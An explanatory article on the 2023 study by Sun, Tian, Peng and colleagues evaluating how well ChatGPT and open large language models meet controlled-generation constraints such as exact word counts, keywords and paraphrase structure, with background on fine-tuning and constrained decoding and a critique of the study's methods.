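# Nanyun Peng and colleagues' 2023 evaluation of large language models on controlled generation

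## Controlled text generation before the 2023 study

In October 2023, Sun, Tian and colleagues released *Evaluating Large Language Models on Controlled Generation Tasks*. They asked whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, keep to a writer's conditions better than smaller models trained for a single task. They tested ChatGPT and several openly available models on five kinds of writing and concluded that large models "struggle at meeting fine-grained hard constraints", such as a request for exactly five words. They presented the work that December in Singapore at EMNLP, one of the main conferences on natural language processing.

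The first four of the nine authors, Jiao Sun, Yufei Tian, Wangchunshu Zhou and Nan Xu, contributed equally. Nanyun (Violet) Peng, who leads a text generation group at the University of California, Los Angeles, is listed eighth. Tian was at the same university, and the other seven came from the University of Southern California, ETH Zurich, Amazon and Google DeepMind.

Controlled generation means producing text that must meet a stated condition. In *A Survey of Controllable Text Generation using Transformer-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), Zhang, Song and colleagues sort the usual conditions into semantic ones (topic, emotion), structural ones (a storyline, the layout of a table the text must describe) and lexical ones (keywords that must appear). The conclusion of the 2023 study depends on a rougher division between hard constraints, which a text either meets or fails, such as "exactly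 five words", and coarse constraints, such as a topic or a positive tone, which many different texts can satisfy.

Researchers draw that line in different places. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, class length, structure and keywords as "hard control", and topic, sentiment and style as "soft control". Sun and colleagues count keywords among the coarse conditions, even though a program can check for a keyword as easily as it can count words. This is presumably because the rest of a sentence containing "dog" can say almost anything. Large models did well with keywords, so by Liang and colleagues' definition they struggled with only some hard constraints.

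### Writing one token at a time

Almost all the models in question are autoregressive: they write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each choice depends only on what is already on the page. At every step the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, a program picks one, and the process repeats with the text one token longer. In symbols, the probability of a whole text is a product,

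P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

and the model supplies the factors from left to right. In ordinary use it never goes back to change a token it has already written.

A rule about the next token is easy to enforce during generation. If a text must not contain a certain word, a program can remove that word from the candidates at every step, which guarantees that the finished text complies. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) call such rules "prefix-checkable" because the words so far show whether the next one breaks the rule.

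A condition on the whole text is harder to impose. Suppose a model must continue "This is a story about a young girl's" with exactly five words, the last of which is "town". It could write "redemption in a small town". But suppose it starts with "redemption in the city". Each word is sensible given the words before it, and none breaks a rule, but adding "town" gives "redemption in the city town", which is not English. A program could enforce the conditions by forcing "town" into fifth place or cutting the text off after five words, but the sentence would still be bad. To avoid "city", the model needed to consider the fifth word when choosing the fourth. With a longer count, or an ending that needs more preparation, it would have to look further ahead.

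### Fine-tuning and constrained decoding

Before chatbots, there were two established ways to make a language model follow constraints, and surveys still divide the field this way. The first is fine-tuning, in which researchers take a model already trained on a large body of general text and train it further on examples of one task, which changes its weights. For the "town" task, each example would be a sentence labeled with its opening, the number of words that follow and the last word. After training on enough examples, the model tends to produce continuations that fit the label.

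*TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) lists the usual complaints about fine-tuning: it needs a lot of data, each new condition requires another round of training, and the extra training can damage the model's general fluency. Fine-tuning also doesn't guarantee that the output will meet the condition. In *Controllable Text Generation for Open-Domain Creativity and Fairness*, an overview of the group's work, Peng (2022) describes an earlier story generator that received a storyline as keywords. Slightly fewer than 80% of those keywords appeared in the finished stories. Peng attributes the general difficulty of control to generating text word by word from left to right.

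Constrained decoding changes how each token is chosen without changing the model's weights. The crudest related method is to let the model write freely and discard every draft that fails. This works in principle but is inefficient, because if one draft in fifty complies, a user needs fifty drafts on average. More refined methods keep several partial drafts and favor those on track to include the required words. Others use a second model to guide generation.

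FUDGE is an example of a guide. The main model proposes candidates for the next token, and a small second model estimates, for each candidate, how likely the finished text is to meet the condition. The program combines this estimate with the main model's probability for the candidate and picks from the result. Yang and Klein tried this on the closing couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. Given the first line, the system had to write a second line that had the right meter and rhyme and ended a sentence. In one case, the line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. After seven syllables, the system wrote "pretty" before "clear", which put "clear" on the tenth.

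The unmodified model, a mid-sized version of OpenAI's GPT-2, never met all three conditions. A fine-tuned version met them 21% of the time, and FUDGE met them 44% of the time. The automatic checker was strict, passing Shakespeare's own lines only 45% of the time, so these figures are a better guide to how the methods rank than to the quality of the verse. Still, they show that an ordinary language model does little to meet such conditions unless it is trained or steered to.

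Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation with Natural Language Instructions*, point out that constrained decoding can lower the quality of the text and slow down generation, and that it often works poorly with new conditions or new combinations of old ones. An unfamiliar condition may require a new classifier, a model that recognizes whether a text has the desired property. Constrained decoding also needs access to the language model's token probabilities, which a person using a chat window does not have.

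### Stating the constraint in the prompt

Instruction tuning offered a way to avoid much of this machinery. It means fine-tuning a model on examples that cover many tasks and each begin with a request in ordinary language. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a model with 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on more than 60 existing datasets, rewritten as instructions such as "Translate this sentence to French". They tested it on types of task excluded from the training, and it beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model was given worked examples in the prompt. In models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, however, instruction tuning made performance on unfamiliar tasks worse.

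Zero-shot prompting gives a model only the instruction. In-context learning, or few-shot prompting, adds a few worked examples to the prompt. The examples do not change the model's weights, so they have no effect on its next conversation. Both methods take far less compute than fine-tuning and need no access to the model's internals.

Zhou and colleagues applied the idea to controlled generation in April 2023, half a year before the larger evaluation (Wangchunshu Zhou is an author of both). Writing instructions for a million sentences by hand would have cost too much, so they took ordinary sentences from the web, used software to detect which conditions each one satisfied, and wrote those conditions as instructions. For example, a sentence containing "Simpson" and "prosecutor" was paired with a request for a text with those keywords. After training on such pairs, an 11-billion-parameter model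 met conditions about as well as constrained decoding did, or better, with no change to the decoder.

Length was one of the conditions, but only as a five-word range, such as 10 to 15 words, which is much easier to meet than an exact number. So by the spring of 2023 there was decent evidence that a model could follow a condition stated in plain words, but much less evidence about whether it could hit a precise target.

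### Sonnets, lyrics and paraphrases

Peng's group had worked for some time on generating text that meets precise targets, mostly because poetry and song have many of them. A sonnet has fourteen lines, a rhyme scheme, and ten syllables per line, or eleven if the line ends with an extra unstressed syllable. In *Zero-shot Sonnet Generation with Discourse-level Planning and Aesthetics Features*, Tian and Peng (2022) set out to generate complete sonnets without training on any poems, since the one available collection held only 3,355 sonnets. Their system first plans a few keywords for each line and finds rhymes with a pronouncing dictionary. It then writes each line backwards, starting from the rhyme word. At every step the decoder keeps only candidates whose stresses fit the meter, and it discards any line that reaches full length without its planned keywords.

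Writing a sentence backwards neatly solves the problem of ending on a required word, because that word is in place from the start. It would help less with the "town" example, where the request also supplies the opening of the sentence, so the difficulty would then be in meeting that opening.

Tian, Narayan-Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Melody-to-Lyric Generation*, built a system that writes lyrics for an existing tune, where the number of notes in a musical phrase sets the number of syllables in the line. Stopping the model at the right count produced incomplete lines such as "Cause the Christmas gift was for", which has the required seven syllables. They therefore fine-tuned a large version of GPT-2 on several related tasks together: writing a line with a given number of syllables, counting the syllables in a finished line, writing lines with a running count after each word,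 and converting words into sounds. During generation, a decoder compared the stresses of each candidate word with the rhythm of the tune, and could either reject a word that did not fit or make it less likely.

Sun, Ma and Peng (2021) built AESOP to restate a sentence in a chosen grammatical form without changing its meaning. Such paraphrases are useful for varying machine-written text and for testing whether a change of wording causes other programs to make mistakes. AESOP is a fine-tuned version of BART, a mid-sized language model from 2020. It receives the sentence and an outline of the desired structure, for instance a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase, and repeats the outline before writing the paraphrase. If a user has no structure in mind, a separate component selects structures that have suited similar sentences.

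Meng, Peng and colleagues (2022) also introduced a more general tool, NADO, in *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle*. It can handle any condition that a yes-or-no test can check on a finished text. The main model writes many samples, and the test marks each as a pass or a fail. A smaller model learns from these marks to estimate, partway through a text, the chance that the main model's finished text will pass. These estimates then influence the choice of each token. Meng and colleagues used NADO to make sure that required keywords appeared and to make translations more formal.

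### What the 2023 study set out to measure

All these systems needed a purpose-built model or decoder to meet conditions that a ChatGPT user could type in a line or two. If ChatGPT met those conditions just as well, much of this effort would be unnecessary. To test this, Sun and colleagues needed scores that a computer could calculate, and they used two for exact counts.

The success rate is the share of outputs that meet the constraint. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between the number requested and the number produced, which gives extra weight to large misses. Suppose a user asks five times for 5 words and gets 5, 4, 5, 7 and 5. Three of the five outputs are right, so the success rate is 0.6. The differences are 0, 1, 0, 2 and 0, their squares add up to 5, and dividing by five gives an MSE of 1. A model that produced 6 words every time would also have an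 MSE of 1, but its success rate would be 0.

Sun and colleagues asked, "Are large language models better than finetuned smaller models at controllability on generation tasks?" They tested this on five tasks and ten benchmarks, which are standard sets of test cases. The table follows their ordering, from the tasks that large models handled best to those they handled worst.

| Task | What the text must respect | Benchmarks |
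|---|---|---|
| Constrained content generation | Sentiment, topic or keywords | Amazon Review, M2D2, CommonGen |
| Story generation | The opening of the story | ROCStories, Writing Prompts |
| Rationale generation (explaining an answer to a multiple-choice question) | The correct answer | CoS-E, ECQA |
| Numerical planning | An opening, a number of words and a last word | Numerical Planning Benchmark (NPB) |
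| Paraphrase generation | The meaning of one sentence and the structure of another | ParaNMT-small, QQP-Pos |

Nine of the ten benchmarks already existed. The team built the tenth, the NPB, to test whether models could write an exact number of words, syllables, sentences or paragraphs, often with a fixed ending.

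## October 2023: asking models for an exact number of words

Sun and colleagues based the NPB on what writers want. A poet, for example, may want to control a line's length and also how it begins and ends, for alliteration or rhyme. Most of the published analysis covers words, one of the benchmark's four units.

### How the word-count test worked

The team drew random sentences from two public collections, one of romance novels and one of short stories from Reddit. They gave the model the first few words of each sentence as a prefix and required its output to end with that sentence's last word. They supplied a prefix because, without one, models produced outputs that were too similar. The prefix's length depended on how many words the model had to add, presumably so that the original sentence would be a correct answer.

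Peng and colleagues asked the model to complete a sentence from a given prefix "using exactly {N} additional words". They specified that the last word counted toward the total, repeated that the sentence had to end with that word, and put the prefix at the end of the prompt for the model to continue. N ran from 2 to 10, with 100 requests at each length, or 900 in all.

A few-shot version of the prompt added a description of the task and three worked examples. The "town" sentence comes from one of these examples. It lists the prefix ("This is a story about a young girl's"), the last word and N, followed by the completed sentence and an explanation that the added part contains exactly five words and ends with "town".

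A program then counted the added words in each output and checked the last word. If a model had continued the same prefix with "redemption in a quiet little town", it would have ended on the right word but added one word too many, for a squared error of 1. "Long slow walk back home" would have been the right length but failed because of its last word.

The team set the sampling temperature to 0.3. Before drawing each token, the sampling program raises every candidate's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 0.3, a token that was twice as likely as another becomes about ten times as likely, so the most likely tokens are drawn more often. The team also limited each draw to the smallest group of tokens that together held 95% of the probability, which excludes very unlikely tokens.

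### Results for word counts

Peng and colleagues compared ChatGPT with three open models of about 7 billion parameters each (Alpaca, Vicuna and Falcon) and with a fine-tuned GPT-2-large, a 2019 model with fewer than a billion parameters. The first three score columns are success rates.

| Model | Count | Last word | Both | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-large, fine-tuned | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.62 |
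| ChatGPT, zero-shot | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 3.64 |
| ChatGPT, few-shot | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.34 | 4.95 |
| Alpaca, zero-shot | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 9.19 |
| Alpaca, few-shot | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 9.76 |
| Vicuna, zero-shot | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 27.68 |
| Vicuna, few-shot | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 13.43 |
| Falcon, zero-shot | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 11.60 |
| Falcon, few-shot | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 13.72 |

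The open models met both conditions at most 9% of the time. The requests were spread evenly from 2 to 10 words, so a program that always added six words would get the count right one time in nine (0.11), with an MSE of 6.67. Some of the open models got the count right more often than this and others less often, but all had a higher MSE. Sun and colleagues concluded that Alpaca was incapable of the task, and the same could fairly be said of the other two.

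ChatGPT did much better than this imaginary program, so the requested number clearly influenced what it wrote. But it met both conditions in only 36% of cases. Training for the task helped GPT-2, a much smaller model, meet them in 60%.

ChatGPT had trouble mostly with the word count. It met another hard constraint, ending on a required word, about three times in four, but only about half of those outputs also had the right length. Of GPT-2's outputs that ended on the required word, 70% had the right length.

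Sun and colleagues describe the task as extremely simple for humans but report no human scores. A person would probably want to cross out a word or two, which the models could not do.

### Where ChatGPT went wrong

The team found that ChatGPT's failed continuations were always too short. Its success rate tended to fall as N rose, with a sudden drop from above 0.6 at five words to about 0.4 at six. With 100 requests at each length, a drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance, although the team picked it out after seeing the results. ChatGPT also did worse on three-word requests than the trend would suggest, and did so again when the team repeated the experiment. Sun and colleagues do not explain either irregularity and leave both to later research.

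They also tried prompts with no required last word, which let the model stop on any word that completed the sentence. At two and three words, ChatGPT hit the count more often when the prompt specified the last word. This makes some sense for a two-word continuation, where a fixed ending leaves only one word to choose. At longer lengths, the fixed ending gave no such advantage.

### Why worked examples did not help

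Adding examples to the prompt, which usually helps a language model, lowered ChatGPT's success rate on the word count from 0.41 to 0.37 and raised its mean squared error. Its success rate on the ending rose from 0.74 to 0.78.

The four-point drop is small, and if the two sets of 900 outputs are independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twelve. The evidence for a drop is stronger when the other results are included. Across all the models and units the team tested both ways, count accuracy was lower with examples in eight of nine comparisons. The exception was Vicuna on word counts, where accuracy was very low to begin with. Examples improved ChatGPT's results on endings but made Falcon's worse.

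Sun and colleagues think the models copied features of the examples, including their length. Three examples can show at most three of the nine possible values of N, and the team found that models were more likely to get the count wrong when none of the examples used the requested number. Adding more examples did not help in those cases. From this they concluded more broadly that language models "do not truly understand task definitions via in-context learning", and cited other research that seemed to agree.

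Peng and colleagues cite *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, a 2023 paper that Peng wrote with Kung. Kung and Peng studied instruction tuning by tampering with the instructions. They trained a model with 770 million parameters on several hundred tasks, each with a written definition and worked examples. In one experiment they reduced the definitions to a list of permitted answers, or removed them entirely where the task called for free text. In another they used "delusive" examples, which were correctly formatted but had wrong answers.

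Models trained on stripped definitions did almost as well on new tasks as models trained on the original definitions. So did models trained on delusive examples, when each task had 50 or fewer training items. On classification tasks, a model with very little instruction tuning gave exactly the right answer 43% of the time, compared with 42.6% for guessing at random among the permitted answers. Kung and Peng concluded that much of the apparent benefit of instruction tuning could come from learning what an answer should look like.

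This supports the reading of the NPB results only indirectly, because it concerns what a model learns during training. In-context learning happens after training, and Kung and Peng found that the content of the examples did matter there. When they put delusive examples in the prompt of a finished model, its scores dropped, especially on analogies such as "soda is to can as water is to what?". They also tested Alpaca, one of the models in the NPB comparison. On tasks that called for free text, removing the definition cut its score from 44.4 to 34.8 on a measure of overlap with a reference answer, so Alpaca was using the definition. They could not run their training experiments on ChatGPT, whose weights are private, and they tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters.

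*Did You Read the Instructions?* (Yin, Vig and colleagues, 2023), which Sun and colleagues also cite, has much the same limits. Yin, Vig and colleagues found that they could delete about 60% of the words in task definitions without hurting performance, and that secondary details and constraints usually made little difference. But they used fine-tuned models of at most 3 billion parameters, and the largest of these did lose some accuracy when the details were missing. If that trend continues in larger models, the result may not apply to ChatGPT.

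The NPB results can be explained without the stronger claim about understanding. The examples could bias the model toward their own lengths and away from the requested number. A model could also register the number correctly and still fail to write a sentence that fits it. One could test the copying explanation by checking whether the wrong outputs cluster around the lengths in the examples. Sun and colleagues don't report this, or separate success rates for numbers that did and did not appear in the examples. Copying is a plausible account of why the examples hurt performance, but it can't explain the zero-shot failures, since those prompts had no examples.

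### Syllables, sentences and paragraphs

Results for the other three units are in the paper's appendix, where the benchmark is called "SPB". This seems to be left over from an earlier name, since Sun and colleagues refer to a "sentence planning benchmark" in the abstract of the conference version. The figures below are for ChatGPT and come from the preprint.

| Unit | Prompt | Count | Ending | Both | MSE |
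|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syllables | Zero-shot | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 4.83 |
| Syllables | Few-shot | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.28 | 6.10 |
| Sentences | Zero-shot | 0.38 | 0.625 | 0.29 | 1.69 |
| Sentences | Few-shot | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 2.05 |
| Paragraphs | Zero-shot | 0.69 | 0.17 | "0." | 3.24 |
| Paragraphs | Few-shot | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 4.43 |

Alpaca met both conditions between 5% and 10% of the time for syllables and sentences, and never for paragraphs. For sentence and paragraph counts, the opening and the required ending were whole sentences. ChatGPT often failed to reproduce an article's closing sentence exactly, so the team accepted any that shared more than two thirds of its tokens with the required one. Even so, only 17% of the articles passed.

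The few-shot paragraph row contains an error. An output that meets both conditions must also have the right ending, so the "both" rate can't be higher than the ending rate, but the table gives 0.34 for both and 0.17 for the ending. Few-shot ChatGPT also scored 0.34 on both conditions in the word-count test, so someone may have copied the number into the wrong table, but that is a guess. The zero-shot entry is "0.", which could mean zero or a number with its decimals missing, so neither paragraph figure for meeting both conditions is usable.

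Sun and colleagues write that the models were best at counting sentences and worst at counting syllables. ChatGPT did worst on syllables by both count accuracy and mean squared error (MSE), but it did best on sentences only by MSE. It produced the right number of paragraphs 69% of the time and the right number of sentences only 38% of the time. However, when it got the number of paragraphs wrong, it was typically off by about three, while its errors on sentences were mostly one or two. Which unit is easier therefore depends on whether near misses deserve credit. The team also gives the range of requested numbers only for words, which makes the units hard to compare.

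### How much weight the comparison can bear

The main result is that a small fine-tuned model, GPT-2, beat ChatGPT, but Sun and colleagues don't describe how they trained it. They don't report how many sentences they used, how they presented N and the last word, or whether the training sentences came from the same romance novels and Reddit stories as the test. If they did, GPT-2 was trained on the style of the test as well as on the task.

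The earlier work on song lyrics shows how much such choices can matter. When Tian and colleagues trained GPT-2-large only to write lines with a given number of syllables, it succeeded about 20% of the time. After they added the related counting exercises, it succeeded 89% of the time with sampling and almost 94% when the program always took the most likely token. Different training could therefore have made the NPB baseline much higher or lower. Li (2024), in *Count Your Words Before They Hatch*, reached 0.98 on word counts with a model of only 125 million parameters, though with different prompts and no required last word.

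For syllables, sentences and paragraphs, the team ran no fine-tuned model. They compare ChatGPT's 37% on syllables with the "close to 90%" from the lyrics project and call it the same task, though the tests differed somewhat. Tian and colleagues tested their model on 672 lines from songs held out of the training data, and it wrote each line from planned keywords with no fixed last word. ChatGPT had to continue a sentence from a novel or a story and end it with a specified word. The gap is wide enough that a specialized model would probably still do better under equal conditions, but nobody measured by how much.

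Sun and colleagues also do not specify which version of ChatGPT they tested. They identify it only by a link to the chat website, with no date, at a time when the name covered both GPT-3.5 and the more capable GPT-4. The scores therefore describe some version from 2023 or slightly before, and nobody can repeat the test on exactly the same system, though other researchers have since tested later models on similar requests. The team worked hard to find good prompts, and they acknowledge that better ones might have changed the scores.

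Peng's team checked whether the sampling settings explained the large models' poor results. They tried temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, and the success rate fell as the temperature rose. They also tried greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, and beam search, which develops several partial drafts at once (eight here) and keeps the most probable. Beam search needs the model's probabilities at every step, so the team presumably tested it only on the open models. Both methods produced mostly plain, very similar outputs, which is a drawback for creative writing but has little to do with counting. The team gives no success rates for either method, but states that no setting brought a large model above the fine-tuned GPT-2, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of one temperature.

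The raw outputs would settle several of these questions, including the one about the impossible paragraph score. According to Ecosyste.ms' *llm-controlgen* (2023), an index entry for the project's code repository, the repository still held only a short readme in October 2024. The readme dates from December 2023 and says the input and output data will be released within about two weeks.

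## The four other tasks, from topic to sentence structure

### Topic, sentiment and keywords

Large models did best on the task in which Sun and colleagues asked them to write a sentence about one of ten topics (such as health or history), an Amazon review "about a random thing" with a given number of stars, or a sentence containing three to five given keywords. The researchers tried each prompt on its own and with five worked examples per category.

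For keywords, the score was the percentage of requested words that appeared in the output. Topic and sentiment are harder for a simple program to check, so the team had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, sort the outputs into categories after showing it five examples of each. An output passed if GPT-3.5 put it in the category specified in the prompt.

| Model | Topic | Sentiment | Keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
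| Diffusion-LM | 68.9 | 83.7 | 93.2 |
| T5, fine-tuned | 67.3 | 83.9 | 94.8 |
| LLaMA, zero-shot | 45.3 | 58.4 | 83.5 |
| LLaMA, few-shot | 63.5 | 85.1 | 93.0 |
| Alpaca, zero-shot | 58.9 | 78.4 | 91.2 |
| Alpaca, few-shot | 65.2 | 86.9 | 94.8 |
| ChatGPT, zero-shot | 66.4 | 84.5 | 97.3 |
| ChatGPT, few-shot | 88.4 | 90.3 | 98.1 |

The T5 model has 3 billion parameters. Diffusion-LM, a non-autoregressive model, starts from random noise and refines the whole text over many steps, while classifiers steer it toward the condition. LLaMA is a general model from Meta, and Alpaca is LLaMA after instruction tuning.

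Sun and colleagues write that ChatGPT beat Diffusion-LM "by a large margin", but the margin depends on the examples. Without them, ChatGPT was 2.5 points behind on topic, less than a point ahead on sentiment and about four points ahead on keywords. Adding examples raised its topic score by 22 points, while Alpaca, Vicuna and Falcon gained only 4 to 6. The team doesn't explain the jump. They also don't report how often GPT-3.5's labels matched people's, so it is hard to tell whether ChatGPT kept to the topic better or wrote sentences that were easier for a closely related model to classify.

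The examples helped every large model on all three conditions but mostly hurt performance on word counts. The models may have copied the examples, which would help when a sentence about health precedes a request for another one, but hurt when a five-word example precedes a request for eight words. Examples also shrank Alpaca's lead over LLaMA on the topic task from 13.6 points to 1.7. The team takes this as a sign that instruction tuning mainly teaches a model to handle requests in ordinary language and adds little to its underlying ability.

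The keyword result is the most solid of the three because it needs no judge. However, it measures the share of keywords included, not the share of sentences that include every keyword. If every request had four keywords and each faulty sentence missed only one, ChatGPT's 98.1% would mean that about 92% of its sentences contained all four. That is still far above the 36% of cases in which it met both conditions of the word-count test.

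### Continuing a story

For ROCStories, a collection of five-sentence stories about everyday events, the models received the first sentence and had to write the other four. For Writing Prompts, which comes from Reddit, they received the first 32 tokens of a longer story. The team scored the results for repetition, diversity and coherence.

*Repetition* is the share of word sequences of a given length that duplicate an earlier one. *Improving Open-Ended Text Generation via Adaptive Decoding* (2024) gives the usual formula:

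rep-n = 1 − (distinct n-word sequences ÷ all n-word sequences).

"The dog saw the dog" contains four two-word sequences, three of them distinct, so its rep-2 is 0.25. *Diversity* is the product of (1 − rep-2), (1 − rep-3) and (1 − rep-4). The example repeats no three- or four-word sequence, so its diversity is 0.75.

*Coherence* compares the opening with the continuation. A model called SimCSE turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two lists. Texts with similar meanings score closer to 1.

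| Writer | ROCStories: diversity | ROCStories: coherence | Writing Prompts: diversity | Writing Prompts: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| GPT-2-XL, nucleus sampling | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| GPT-2-XL, Look-back | 0.92 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| Vicuna | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Falcon | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| ChatGPT | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.52 |

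Nucleus sampling, also used in the word-count test, excludes very unlikely tokens. Look-back, which two of the study's authors helped develop, compares the token probabilities at each step with those at earlier steps to detect repetition and drift.

Sun and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT and Vicuna wrote more fluent and coherent stories than GPT-2-XL did with any decoding method. Their results support this for coherence on ROCStories, but on Writing Prompts, GPT-2-XL with Look-back decoding practically tied with ChatGPT and beat Vicuna on both measures. GPT-2-XL is also a weak baseline because it is a general model from 2019 that the team did not fine-tune for stories, so the comparison doesn't show how small models trained for the task would perform.

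The measures are also a problem. On Writing Prompts, human authors scored well below ChatGPT on both diversity and coherence, though it seems unlikely that they wrote worse stories. A continuation that merely repeated its opening would get a perfect coherence score, but good stories tend to move away from where they began. The prompts set a length limit ("within 4 very short sentences" for ROCStories), but none of the scores measures whether the models kept to it.

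### Explaining an answer

The team tested rationales, or explanations of an answer, by how much they helped a second model, Flan-T5-XXL, answer multiple-choice questions about everyday life. They measured the rationales' value as the difference between the model's accuracy with and without them.

Flan-T5 got 87% of the questions right without rationales. Rationales that crowd workers wrote for the CoS-E dataset raised this to 92%, and those from ECQA, a more carefully made dataset with the same questions, raised it to 99%.

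A rationale can help by giving the answer away. Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) had studied this problem in the same two datasets in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*. One question asks where in Spanish-speaking North America a person can get a great cup of coffee, and its rationale is that Mexico is one of the largest coffee producers. Anyone who sees "mexico" among the options can pick it without reading the question. Another rationale, "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it", helps with a question about a punctured basketball without naming the answer, "full of air".

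Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues found that people who saw only the options and the rationale picked the right answer in 78% of ECQA cases and 43% of CoS-E cases. ECQA's rationales contained more useful background knowledge, but some of their effect on Flan-T5 probably came from revealing the answer.

Peng and colleagues therefore used two prompts. Both contained the question, the options, the correct answer and a request for an explanation. The second also included an instruction not to mention the correct answer in the explanation. The table shows Flan-T5's accuracy with the resulting explanations.

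| Source of rationale | Answer allowed | Answer forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Vicuna | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Alpaca | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| LLaMA | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Falcon | 0.83 | 0.65 |

Sun and colleagues emphasize that ChatGPT's 0.98 is on par with the 0.99 for ECQA, and conclude that large models can write "human-level rationales". But a note giving only the correct option would presumably score about as well, so the similar scores are weak evidence about the quality of the explanations. The second column, where the rationales could not name the answer, is more informative. ChatGPT's rationales still raised Flan-T5's accuracy by six points, Alpaca's left it about the same, and those from the other three open models made it clearly worse than with no rationale.

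"Do not mention the answer" is itself a hard constraint that a program could easily check, but the team doesn't report how often the models followed it. If ChatGPT sometimes mentioned the answer, its 0.93 is partly due to those mentions. Even if it never did, it had the answer and could point to it by ruling out the other options.

### Paraphrasing to a given structure

In the last task, a model must paraphrase one sentence using the grammatical structure of another, called the exemplar. Sun, Ma and Peng give the example of paraphrasing "by his side crouched a huge black wolfish dog" with the exemplar "a giant yellow bird lives on it". A good answer would be "a huge black wolfish dog squatted down beside him".

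The team compared sentence structures using tree edit distance. A program called a parser turns each sentence into a tree, with the whole sentence at the top, its main phrases below, and smaller phrases and words further down. The distance is the smallest number of labels one must add, remove or change to turn one tree into the other. *Controllable Paraphrase Generation with a Syntactic Exemplar* (2019) had proposed removing the words first, so that only the grammar counts.

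Sun and colleagues also cut off everything below the main phrases. The dog sentence then consists of a prepositional phrase ("by his side"), a verb phrase and a full stop. The bird sentence has a noun phrase in place of the prepositional phrase. Changing that one label turns the first tree into the second, so the distance is 1. The good paraphrase has the same shortened tree as the bird sentence, so its distance is 0. The measure is coarse enough that "this is nice" also gets a distance of 0.

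The team checked meaning by comparing each output with a reference paraphrase, using BLEU and several similar scores. BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share, and a higher score is better. The team gave ChatGPT five worked examples in each case and compared it with AESOP, the paraphrasing system from Peng's group, with 140 million parameters.

| System | ParaNMT-small: BLEU | ParaNMT-small: distance from exemplar | QQP-Pos: BLEU | QQP-Pos: distance from exemplar |
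|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, no structure requested | 10.8 | 1.5 | 6.7 | 1.8 |
| ChatGPT, exemplar | 14.3 | 1.2 | 10.5 | 1.4 |
| ChatGPT, structure described in words | 13.6 | 1.4 | 9.0 | 1.8 |
| AESOP | 22.9 | 0.5 | 47.3 | 0.3 |

AESOP scored best on every measure, but the BLEU gap exaggerates its lead. In the 2021 AESOP paper, Sun, Ma and Peng also scored the original sentences unchanged. These got 18.8 on ParaNMT-small and 17.2 on QQP-Pos, higher than ChatGPT's best on either dataset. An unchanged sentence keeps its meaning perfectly, so ChatGPT may have scored lower only because it chose different words from the reference. AESOP had trained on paraphrases from the same two datasets and could learn their typical wording.

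The structural distances are better evidence. On average, asking ChatGPT to follow the exemplar brought its output only 0.3 or 0.4 of a change closer to the exemplar's structure than asking for any paraphrase. This result doesn't depend on AESOP, and it suggests the request had little effect. The team also noticed that ChatGPT sometimes borrowed the exemplar's meaning, which would be like writing about a bird instead of the dog.

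To prevent this, they replaced the exemplar with ChatGPT's description of its shortened tree. This didn't improve the results, and the descriptions may be part of the reason. One tree represents a question that opens with a word such as "how" or "why", but ChatGPT described it as having a subordinate clause before the main clause.

AESOP also had an advantage here. Its scores match those of a version that receives four levels of the exemplar's tree, while ChatGPT's descriptions covered two. With the exemplar prompt, ChatGPT received the whole exemplar sentence but had to work out its structure. When Sun, Ma and Peng limited AESOP to two levels, its BLEU scores fell to 20.7 and 36.8, still well above ChatGPT's.

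*Teaching Models to Improve on Tape* (2024) reuses the paraphrase task but scores structure more strictly, giving credit only for an exact match. It also uses a classifier to judge whether the meaning is the same, which removes the penalty for new wording.

### What the ranking compares

Sun and colleagues call their ranking a spectrum, but the opponents differ from task to task.

| Task, from best to worst | ChatGPT's opponent | Result for ChatGPT |
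|---|---|---|
| Topic, sentiment, keywords | Fine-tuned T5 and GPT-2, Diffusion-LM | Ahead with examples, mixed without |
| Stories | GPT-2-XL, not fine-tuned | Ahead on ROCStories, nearly level on Writing Prompts |
| Rationales | Human writers | About level |
| Numerical planning | Fine-tuned GPT-2-large, on word counts only | Behind |
| Paraphrase | AESOP, fine-tuned | Behind |

The team set out to compare large models with fine-tuned ones, but only three of the five tasks do so. The order of tasks within the spectrum also depends on judgment, because BLEU scores and the accuracy of a model reading rationales have no common scale. The contrast between the top and the bottom is more convincing than the exact position of any task, especially the two in the middle.

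### Later tests of the ranking

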